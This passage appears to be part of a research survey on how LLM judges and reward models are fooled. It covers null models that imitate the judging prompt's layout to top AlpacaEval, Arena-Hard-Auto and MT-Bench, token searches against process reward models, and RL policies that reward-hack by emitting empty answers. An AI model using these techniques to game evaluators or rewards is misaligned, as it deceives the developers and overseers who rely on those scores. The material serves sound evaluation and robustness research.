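| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 67.4% | 73.8% |

The basic injection fell up to 15 points short of the adaptive search, but the best fixed attack came within about 6 points on every judge. Both fixed measures ranked the judges in nearly the same order as the search. The difference between the two commercial models and the three open ones was the clearest and appeared in every test. Differences within those groups are less certain, because each figure has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points.

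On Llama-3.2-3B the basic injection did slightly better than the search, but the difference is well within that margin. This doesn't show that the judge resists optimization, because a real adversary could try the basic injection first and search only if it failed, so its success rate should be at least 60.1%. A search that does worse than a single command probably ran out of budget or started in the wrong place.

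The success criterion also makes the levels hard to interpret. Maloyan counts an attack as successful if the score changes by at least two points or the comparative verdict changes. As described, this would include cases where the judge lowered the score because it recognized the attack, as Llama-3.1-8B often seems to have done in RobustJudge. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which served as judges, are also several generations behind the systems developers use in late 2026.

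The two sets of results probably differ because of what was on the fixed list and how far the search moved beyond it. Maloyan's fixed attacks were already strong, and his search added only a few points. The five simple injections in RobustJudge were weak, and the searches rewrote the answer completely. A developer can use a strong fixed list to reject the worst judges, since an attack that already works needs no optimization. A low success rate is much harder to interpret, because the judge may be robust or the list may be missing the attack that would work.

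## Constant answers that topped length-controlled leaderboards

Developers want to know how people will rate a new model, but collecting enough votes can take weeks or months. The votes usually come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench use an AI judge to estimate the same preferences more cheaply. A high score on any of these benchmarks is good publicity, so developers have a reason to optimize for the judge.

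### From verdicts to a ranking

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, the judge compares the new model's answer with a baseline answer and gives the probability that the new one is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo (GPT-4-1106-preview) both writes the baseline answers and acts as the judge.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. The judge writes its own answer first, then compares the model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It compares each pair in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for estimating strength from pairwise contests, turns the verdicts into a win rate.

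MT-Bench has 80 questions and no baseline. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and models are ranked by their average.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong LLM judges matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts matched each other. The benchmarks differ in how well they separate similar models. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that, among 20 leading models, MT-Bench could confidently distinguish 22.6% of pairs and Arena-Hard-Auto 87.4%.

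### Removing the advantage of length

AlpacaEval's judge prefers long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model for as much detail as possible, which raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

Their correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

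P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(M + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + I)

M is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between their two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The logistic function converts the total into a probability. Because tanh levels off, each extra paragraph matters less than the one before.

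The second step sets the length difference to zero and averages over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(M + I)

Suppose a judge with φ = 0.8 scores a model that is slightly weaker than the baseline (M = −0.2) and writes answers one standard deviation longer. The instruction is of average difficulty, so I = 0. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, and the predicted win rate is logistic(0.41), or 60%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so the model appears to beat the baseline only because its answers are longer.

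The correction worked well on real models. When Dubois and colleagues varied the requested length, the baseline model's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Several open models fell in the ranking, while commercial models, which often gave shorter answers, rose. Dubois and colleagues note that this would be expected if developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers. Some sensitivity to length remained. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

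Dubois and colleagues also considered an adversary who knew about the length correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length. The correction thus created a weakness that the original judge did not have, raising the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

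Arena-Hard-Auto has a similar correction, called style control, that covers headings, bold text and lists as well as length. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its style-controlled score from 41.7 to 39.8. Li, Chiang and colleagues concluded that nobody could game the corrected scores through length or formatting. Their experiment was a fixed test, and it supports that conclusion for models told to write longer or more heavily formatted answers.

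### A model that ignores the question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, released in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Zheng, Pang and colleagues attacked all three benchmarks with null models, which return the same text for every question. Their attacker can query the judge but doesn't have its weights or the benchmark's questions.

The first constant answers were persuasive texts written by ChatGPT, such as claims to meet every evaluation criterion. They won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0. An auditor who tested the judge with a list of such answers would have concluded that it could recognize an empty reply.

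The next answer imitated the layout of the judging prompt, so that the judge mistook a fake comparison for the real one. The researchers designed this structure by hand to work in either position, then added a prefix found by random search. The search used a few questions from a public dataset, changed one token at a time, and kept each change that did not make the judge less likely to favour the null model.

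| Benchmark | Hand-designed structure | Structure plus random search | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control raised the hand-designed cheating answer's win rate by 17 points because that answer was much shorter than the baseline's. The regression estimates how the model would have done with answers of equal length, but that estimate means little for a text that wins by confusing the judge about what it is comparing.

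A correction for any other known bias would have the same problem. A regression can remove a feature's effect only if someone has included that feature. The effect of anything else that makes a model win ends up mostly in M, the benchmark's measure of quality. An attack on the judging prompt is therefore scored as an excellent answer. Adding a variable for such attacks would help little, since an operator who could detect them would disqualify the model.

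### What the structure achieved and what search added

With GPT-4 as the judge, most of the success came from the hand-designed structure, and search alone achieved almost nothing. Zheng and colleagues adapted two earlier attacks to null models, JudgeDeceiver and the learned phrases of Raina and colleagues, and both had win rates of 0.0%. The adapted version of JudgeDeceiver used random search instead of gradients, so these were not full tests of the original attacks.

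The results on open judges were very different. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Judge | Hand-designed structure | Structure plus random search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.1% | 95.3% |

For GPT-4, the case mainly shows that the fixed tests were missing a category. An answer with no content should never win, but the simplest structure the researchers tried had a length-controlled win rate of 16.9%, and an intermediate one had 38.8%. A fixed list that included even a crude imitation of the judging prompt would therefore have exposed the weakness. It would still have greatly understated the damage, because the researchers reached 76.8% only after some trial and error.

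Optimization had a large effect on the open judges. Counting each verdict as a win or a loss, the hand-designed answer won none of its 805 comparisons when Llama-3-70B was the judge. By the usual calculation, its true win rate on similar questions was below about 0.4%, but that bound is valid only for that text. After the search changed the text, the null model won 93.7% of the comparisons. The researchers did not report a search without the structure on these judges, so the structure may have been necessary there too.

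A developer choosing a judge by the fixed test would have rejected GPT-4 as by far the most vulnerable, but after the search it had the lowest figure of the five. The comparison is not quite fair, because the search ran for 384 steps with ten training questions on GPT-4, and for 8,192 steps with eight on the Llama judges. At one judgment per question per step, that is about 3,800 judgments against 65,500. GPT-4 might have done as badly as the others in a longer search.

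Zheng and colleagues suggest that the structure worked on GPT-4 because GPT-4 was better at following instructions, including instructions hidden in an answer. Among four OpenAI judges, those that followed instructions better were also more likely to favour the null model. Four models from one company are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that a more capable judge is safer.

Keeping the benchmark's questions secret gave little protection. Searching directly on them raised the win rate against the Llama judges from about 95% to over 99%. Changing the judge helped more. When GPT-3.5 judged the answers made for GPT-4, the hand-designed answer won 13.5% of the time and the optimized one 0.4%, which suggests that the search had fitted the prefix closely to GPT-4.

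### Defences

One proposed defence is to publish only paraphrases of the judging prompt and keep the real one private. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite AlpacaEval's prompt four times, ran the search on the rewrites with Llama-3-8B as the judge, and tested the result on the original. The null model still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1%, compared with 95.4% when the attacker knew the prompt. But the rewrites changed only the wording and kept the headings and layout that the attack imitates, so a private layout might have protected the judge better.

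They also tried a perplexity filter, the same kind of check for improbable text that Raina and colleagues used. They set its threshold at the highest perplexity among the baseline's answers, so that it would reject none of them. The hand-designed answer stayed below the threshold and kept its 76.8% win rate. Such structured text is fairly predictable, unlike most learned phrases.

Reminding the judge to prioritize its first instruction reduced the win rate to 62.5%. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters, reduced it to almost zero by inserting or swapping 20% of characters. But swapping only 1.25% of characters also reduced GPT-4o's win rate for genuine answers to almost zero. The researchers seem to have altered only the evaluated model's answers, so the judge was comparing GPT-4o's damaged text with a clean baseline. Damaging both might be fairer, though the judge would still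 have to grade damaged text.

The reminder and SmoothLLM were tested only on the hand-designed answer. No new search was run against either defense, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

### Would anyone fail to notice?

Anyone who read one of these outputs would see that it did not answer the question. An operator could also reject models that always return the same text, or answers that copy the judging prompt's layout. The experiment is therefore limited as a warning about leaderboard fraud, and Zheng and colleagues call it mainly a proof of concept.

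A less conspicuous version would have to respond to each question, vary its wording and hide the part that misleads the judge. The first two are easy to achieve by appending the attack to ordinary answers. When the researchers did this with GPT-3.5's answers, search pushed the win rate above 90% with both Llama judges. Hiding the attack is harder. The researchers expect that an adversary could use a language model to write subtler versions, but they did not build one, and their results give some reason to doubt it, because the fluent persuasive answers failed and the simpler structures worked less well than the elaborate one.

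The reply also depends on someone reading the answers or knowing what to filter. During training, a policy can produce far more text than people can check, and often only the judge's score determines the reward. A policy can also find a trick that nobody designed. One learned through training to give an empty answer, which a filter for copied layout would not catch.

### What the benchmarks have changed since

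AlpacaEval's maintainers publicly acknowledged the result. In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, one of the researchers, posting as xszheng2020 (2024), asked them to add the null model to the leaderboard, and they accepted the request on 23 October 2024. The judge appears not to have changed. A copy of AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* stored in April 2026 still lists GPT-4-1106-preview as both baseline and judge, although the copy may be older than that date.

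Arena-Hard-Auto has changed more. The first version, from April 2024, used GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as its judges. That version must date from April 2025 or later, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month. The published prefix probably fails against the new judges, because it transferred badly to GPT-3.5, but an attacker could run the search again.

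MT-Bench remains in use. An October 2025 comparison by OpenEuroLLM, a European language-model project, lists four software toolkits that run it, including the project's own JudgeArena. JudgeArena also runs the other two benchmarks and lets users choose the judge, which makes it harder to prepare an attack for a particular judge, provided that the operator does not announce the choice in advance.

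The null-model results all come from judges released in 2023 and 2024, so the exact win rates are weak evidence about current judges. But attacks that forge part of a judge's input still work on newer models. For example, forged safety checks fooled GPT-6 Astra.

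## Process reward models tested by fixed edits, gradient search and reinforcement learning

A process reward model scores each step of reasoning, while the judges in the earlier cases gave one verdict on a whole answer. Developers use the step scores to pick the best of several solutions or to train the model that writes them.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested open process reward models for mathematics with fixed edits, gradient search, and reinforcement learning that used the model's score as its only reward. The third test is the most relevant to debate, because developers would also train a debater by reinforcement learning.

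The study covers two families of models. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM comes in two sizes, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step. Tiwari and colleagues therefore combined the step scores r₁ to rₙ differently for each family:

Skywork score = rₙ, the score of the last step

Qwen score = the lowest of r₁, …, rₙ

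An adversary can change the last step's score by adding text to the end of a solution. The lowest step score is harder to raise because it stays low as long as any step scores badly.

### Fixed edits

The solutions came from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the first error in each solution. GPT-4o edited them in eight ways. Four change only the wording or the order within a step, so the score should stay the same. The other four break the reasoning or its connection to the question, so the score should fall. The table gives the mean change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

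| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing and changes in verbosity moved the vast majority of scores by less than 0.1, so an auditor looking for style bias would have passed both models. The study's 2025 predecessor, also titled *Reward Under Attack*, used only fixed edits and concluded that process reward models were generally robust to superficial changes, though it warned that many corrupted solutions kept high scores.

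The tests of logic gave mixed results. Qwen-7B's score fell sharply when the numbers in the question changed, but by only 0.32 on average when the solution belonged to a different question. The paper's text describes Skywork-7B as reliably penalizing these mismatches, with drops clustered around 0.8, and Qwen-7B as mostly missing them. Skywork-7B's mean drop of 0.20 doesn't fit that description, so it is unclear which model handles mismatched questions better.

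Some of the apparent misses may also be harmless edits. In the paper's example of an unsupported assumption, the edit adds a sentence assuming that two numbers are greater than 20, which does not necessarily invalidate the solution. The automatic check confirmed only that the assumption was present, and the researchers reviewed by hand only the edits that changed a score by more than 0.5.

Qwen-7B did worse on a different set of harmless edits. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, inserted whole steps that restated or rechecked earlier work, and the score it gave rose by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. The two results are compatible, because a 10% rise in a low score is small (from 0.30 to 0.33, for example) and an extra step is a bigger change than a wordier sentence.

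The method of combining step scores may matter too. For a reward model that averages them, Shihab and colleagues show that adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the score by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

Adding three steps that average 0.9 to six that average 0.6 would therefore raise the score from 0.6 to 0.7. Under the lowest-score rule, adding them would not raise the score unless they also raised the scores of the original steps.

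### Gradient search

Tiwari and colleagues next searched for a sequence of tokens that would raise the score of any flawed solution. They placed the tokens after the solution for the Skywork models and before it for Qwen-7B, where text added after the first wrong step would have no effect. The search maximized

average score with the tokens added − λ × entropy of the tokens

Each position in the sequence begins as a high-entropy mixture of many possible tokens. Raising λ during the search pushes each position towards a single token, so the result is text an adversary could submit. The researchers ran 1,000 iterations on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, then tried the tokens on eight solutions to problems from the 2025 contest. The table shows the results with 100 tokens.

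| Reward model | 2024 solutions, used in the search | 2025 solutions, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

Eight solutions are enough to show that Skywork-1.5B has a serious weakness. No score can exceed 1, so an average of 0.924 means each of the eight scored at least 0.39, which is above the average before the attack. The tokens were mostly connecting words and formatting. Shorter sequences raised scores less, with 50 tokens adding 0.22 on the held-out solutions and a single token adding 0.03.

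The result for Skywork-7B is much less certain. The average rose by less than 0.06, and a large increase on one solution could account for that. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the larger model's size gave it some protection. That is plausible, but they compared only two sizes, with one random seed, and a longer search might have found a better sequence.

They also describe Qwen-7B as resisting optimization entirely, which is too strong. On the solutions used in the search, its average score was 0.437 with 100 added tokens and 0.658 with none. Since adding the tokens lowered the score, the search probably worked badly, and a better sequence may exist.

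### Reinforcement learning

The policy in the third test was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model. It wrote groups of solutions to the 2024 AIME problems, and training made it more likely to produce solutions that scored above their group's average. Tiwari and colleagues ran the test once with Skywork-1.5B as the reward model and once with Qwen-7B.

With Skywork-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, about one of the contest's 30 problems. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

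With Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, then stopped. It had become a null model like those that topped the leaderboards, except that nobody had designed its answer.

This worked because a solution's score is the lowest score among its steps. A process reward model reads a solution in order, so a step's score does not depend on what comes after it. Suppose three steps score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40. The whole solution scores 0.40, but the first step alone would score 0.99. Leaving out later steps can never reduce the lowest score, so a policy that often makes mistakes gains by stopping before it makes one.

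The flat accuracy is weaker evidence than the high rewards, because a policy with 1.5 billion parameters may have been too small to learn to solve AIME problems from any reward. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model of the same size with rewards for correct final answers. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 33.5% to 40.6%, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 13.3% to 10.0%, a loss of one problem. Tiwari and colleagues did not report a comparison run with rewards for correct final answers, so their results cannot show how much a good reward model would have helped their policy.

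Whatever the policy could have learned, Skywork-1.5B's rewards were too high. Its score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it averaged more than 0.8 on solutions that were almost all wrong.

Stronger policies also learn to exploit process reward models, sometimes after real improvement. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against their own process reward model, and the best saved version averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, up from 39.5%. At step 270, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, because the policy had begun to give empty or irrelevant replies, such as a thank-you. An auditor who stopped the test at step 200 would have concluded that the reward model was working well.

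Cheng and colleagues call this kind of hacking inevitable when a process reward model supplies the only reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may not always happen within a normal training run. The paper compares a reward model trained on human labels for each step with one trained on the same solutions without those labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B hacked the first within 50 iterations by giving empty or nearly empty answers. When it was trained against the second, its accuracy improved and it showed no sign of hacking over the full 532 iterations.

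The second reward model also held up against a smaller mathematics policy, but a general-purpose policy, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked it after about 100 iterations. Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped, and its sample answers scored between 0.94 and 0.99. A reward model that holds up in training against two policies can therefore still be hacked by a third.

The human labels seem to have caused the empty answers. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the first model's training method with labels generated by the second model, the policy learned to put a full solution into a single long step instead of giving empty answers.

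### Why training found what gradient search missed

Of the three reward models in the March 2026 study, Qwen-7B had the best result under gradient search and the worst under reinforcement learning. A developer who ran only the gradient search would have chosen it over Skywork-1.5B as a training reward and ended up with a policy that solved nothing.

The gradient search was more restricted than the policy trained with reinforcement learning. It could only add text to a flawed solution, so the wrong step remained and kept the lowest score down unless the added tokens made that step look correct, which is difficult. Access to the model's gradients did not make up for this restriction. The policy could write anything, including an answer that had no wrong step because it contained no mathematics.

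The search's poor performance probably contributed as well. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) similarly reports that existing attacks on text models usually failed against reward models that score whole answers, while an adversary trained by reinforcement learning succeeded. The paper attributes the failures partly to the attacks being designed for weaker models such as BERT, an early language model. A better gradient attack might have narrowed the gap in both studies.

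Reinforcement learning is also not always the stronger test. The suffix found for Skywork-1.5B is more useful to an adversary that wants to pass off a particular wrong solution as correct, because a policy that writes one empty sentence doesn't help with that.

Best-of-n sampling can also miss a weakness that training finds. Gadetsky and colleagues had both of their reward models choose the best of eight answers, and the chosen answers were correct 60.0% and 60.1% of the time. A developer could not have predicted from those figures that one of the two would fail almost immediately as a training reward. The eight answers came from an ordinary model, so there may never have been an empty one to choose.

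These comparisons are less convincing because the March 2026 study ran all three tests on only one model, Qwen-7B. It did not test Skywork-7B with reinforcement learning, and it left Skywork-1.5B out of the main set of fixed edits. The evidence that the optimizers give different results therefore comes mainly from one reward model, one search that worked badly and one weak policy. The collapse is better supported, because Cheng, Gadetsky and their colleagues found similar behaviour with other reward models and larger policies.

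### Rephrasing a trained policy's answers

Tiwari and colleagues also applied a fixed edit to solutions from the policy trained against Skywork-1.5B. They had the policy solve the 2025 AIME problems, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. If the policy had earned its higher scores by reasoning better, rephrasing should have changed the scores little.

The average score was 0.246 for the policy before training and 0.641 after it. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's score to 0.472. The share of the gain that came from style is therefore

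(0.641 − 0.472) ÷ (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 ÷ 0.395 = 43%

Rephrasing lowered Skywork-7B's score by an average of 0.02 on ordinary solutions and by about eight times as much on the trained policy's solutions. The original audit tested wording that had not been optimized to raise the reward model's score, so it could not detect how much the score would depend on wording after a policy had been trained to raise it.

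However, the two figures come from different models, the 0.02 from the 7B version and the 0.169 from the 1.5B version. The study doesn't report the effect of rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions, which would have shown how much rephrasing in general changes Skywork-1.5B's scores. The share due to style would fall to 38% if that change were also 0.02, and to 17% if it were 0.10.

Much of the other 57% of the gain was probably also exploitation of the reward model, because accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. Tiwari and colleagues call this part the content component because it survived rephrasing, but a longer solution or a more impressive sequence of steps would also survive rephrasing, even if the mathematics were no better.

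Rerunning the fixed edits in this way takes little compute and does not require knowing the correct answers. A developer could repeat the test at intervals during training and look for a growing reaction to edits that used to be harmless. But rephrasing alone would probably have missed the collapse with Qwen-7B, since another sentence promising a step-by-step solution would presumably score just as well. Pairing the policy's answers with the wrong questions should have exposed it, because the same sentence fits every question.

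### Whether other fixed edits could have given a warning

In the original table, removing the question lowered Qwen-7B's score by only 0.07 on average, which suggests that its scores depended little on whether a solution answered the question. The policy later exploited a reward model that gave full marks to a sentence that didn't answer the question. The two results may be related, but this is an inference that the study did not test. Still, an auditor who included this edit would have had more reason for concern than one who tested only style edits.

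Earlier work found evidence of the same insensitivity in other models. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used Skywork-1.5B to choose the best of 16 solutions, with and without the question. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single solution. Most of the benefit of selection therefore remained when the reward model was not given the question.

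Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent. This fits the table better than Tiwari and colleagues' description of them as fluency detectors. Changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution just as fluent but makes it contradict the question, and this lowered Qwen-7B's score by 0.85 points. A sentence with no mathematics in it creates no such contradiction.

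The warning was still ambiguous. A reader can often work out the question from a complete solution, so a small drop may be reasonable. Insensitivity to the question also didn't indicate what form the hacking would take. Skywork-1.5B was insensitive too, but the policy trained against it wrote elaborate wrong solutions instead of empty ones.

A more direct test would keep only the first sentence of each solution and check whether the score fell. None of the eight edits does this. The closest one removes the second half of each solution, which often changed Skywork-1.5B's scores considerably. Xu and colleagues measured only the size of those changes, but an auditor would need to know whether the unfinished solutions scored higher or lower.

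## Reward models under growing optimization, and whether benchmark scores foresee the decline

Some of the policies that hacked process reward models had improved first, so a flawed reward model can be useful up to a point. To use one safely, a developer needs to know roughly where that point is. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of how true quality changes as optimization increases. They found that true quality rises and then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches this as the standard account.

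### A large model in place of the truth

The reward models in these experiments learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual assumption behind the training:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(score of A − score of B)

Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues set it at the average score of the starting policy.

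Tracking true quality with human labels would have been very expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

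The drawback is that the experiment treats the gold model's errors as correct. If a policy exploited an error that the proxy and the gold model shared, it would be recorded as an improvement. The decline might therefore start earlier if human judges were the standard.

### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the optimized policy's answers, of

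log(probability under the optimized policy ÷ probability under the starting policy)

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the optimized policy favours answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n (the logarithms here are natural):

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

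reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how much true reward the optimization gains at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Each method has its own coefficients, which also depend on the proxy's size and training data.

The table is an illustration with invented coefficients. It compares two reward models under best-of-n sampling, both with α = 1.

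| d | Samples per prompt (n) | True reward, β = 0.2 | True reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.80 | 2.40 |

With β = 0.2, true reward peaks at d = 2.5 and falls back to its d = 1 level by d = 4. With β = 0.1, it is still rising at d = 4. A developer who tested both models with two samples per prompt would see almost no difference between them, because the βd term is tiny when d is close to zero.

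In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is very sensitive to β. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5. A rough estimate of β would therefore be a poor guide to when to stop training.

The best-of-n formula is well supported, since Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure, since its slope is infinite at d = 0 and it probably fails near that point. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain, so d = 4 doesn't mean the same thing in both. The methods looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead.

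Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed. The fitted curves therefore all meet at d = 1, where log d is zero, and separate afterwards. The formula has problems near the start, so the meeting point shouldn't be taken too literally, but the fit suggests that proxy size mattered mainly later in training.

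A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their true rewards peaked at almost the same KL.

A fixed test might still reveal a difference that light optimization does not. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If this were true in general, a developer could predict the decline from that loss without running any optimization.

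### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the usual fixed measure, accuracy on labelled pairs. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of answer pairs, and judged the optimized policy by

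outcome = gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy ÷ gold reward gained by optimizing the gold model itself

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for best-of-n. Based on the Pearson correlation, accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation in outcomes under best-of-n and 41% under PPO. But proxy reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality.

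A developer who chose the most accurate proxy would have done fairly well. Under PPO, the resulting policy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52. A policy that always ranked first would score 1, and one that always ranked second would score 0.5.

These figures may overstate how well accuracy predicts a reward model's performance under optimization. Flipping labels at random gives a reward model errors with little pattern, but the errors that a policy exploits are usually systematic.

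A simple model explains why accuracy should help and why it isn't enough. Suppose that the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. When optimization raises the proxy score by one point, true reward then rises on average by

variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

More noise means lower accuracy and a smaller gain, so accuracy would predict how far true reward falls short of the proxy score. But the fraction is always positive, so true reward would never decline. Gao and colleagues point out that the decline they observed must have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or errors that depend on the kind of answer. Accuracy on ordinary pairs may not measure those errors at all.

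Wen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. As best-of-n sampling increased, true reward hardly fell with one gold model but fell noticeably for nearly every proxy with another, even though some of the proxies had similar accuracy in both cases.

The choice of test answers also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the preferred answers were of middling quality and the rejected ones were poor. For PPO, it was most predictive when the preferred answers were among the highest-ranked and the rejected ones were middling. This difference makes sense if PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers than best-of-n does, because the reward model then has to rank good answers correctly.

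Matching the subject of the test to the subject of training was of limited help. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with the outcome on mathematics at 0.61 under best-of-n, but at only 0.15 under PPO. Calibration correlated only weakly with the outcome (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO), though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking it alongside human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

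### Test designs that track overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building a fixed test. They used 14 publicly available reward models and high-school mathematics problems, where the correctness of the final answer can serve as the truth. For each reward model, they ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 1,024 and calculated a degree of overoptimization:

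γ = area between the true-reward and proxy-reward curves ÷ area under the true-reward curve

γ is zero when the curves coincide. Because γ measures any gap between them, a reward model can have a high γ even if true reward never falls.

All the tests check whether a reward model scores correct solutions above wrong ones, but they differ in the source and number of those solutions. The table shows r², the share of the variation in γ that each test's score accounts for, for two policies that generate the solutions for best-of-n.

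| Correct solutions in the test | Wrong solutions in the test | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by an early GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by the same early GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
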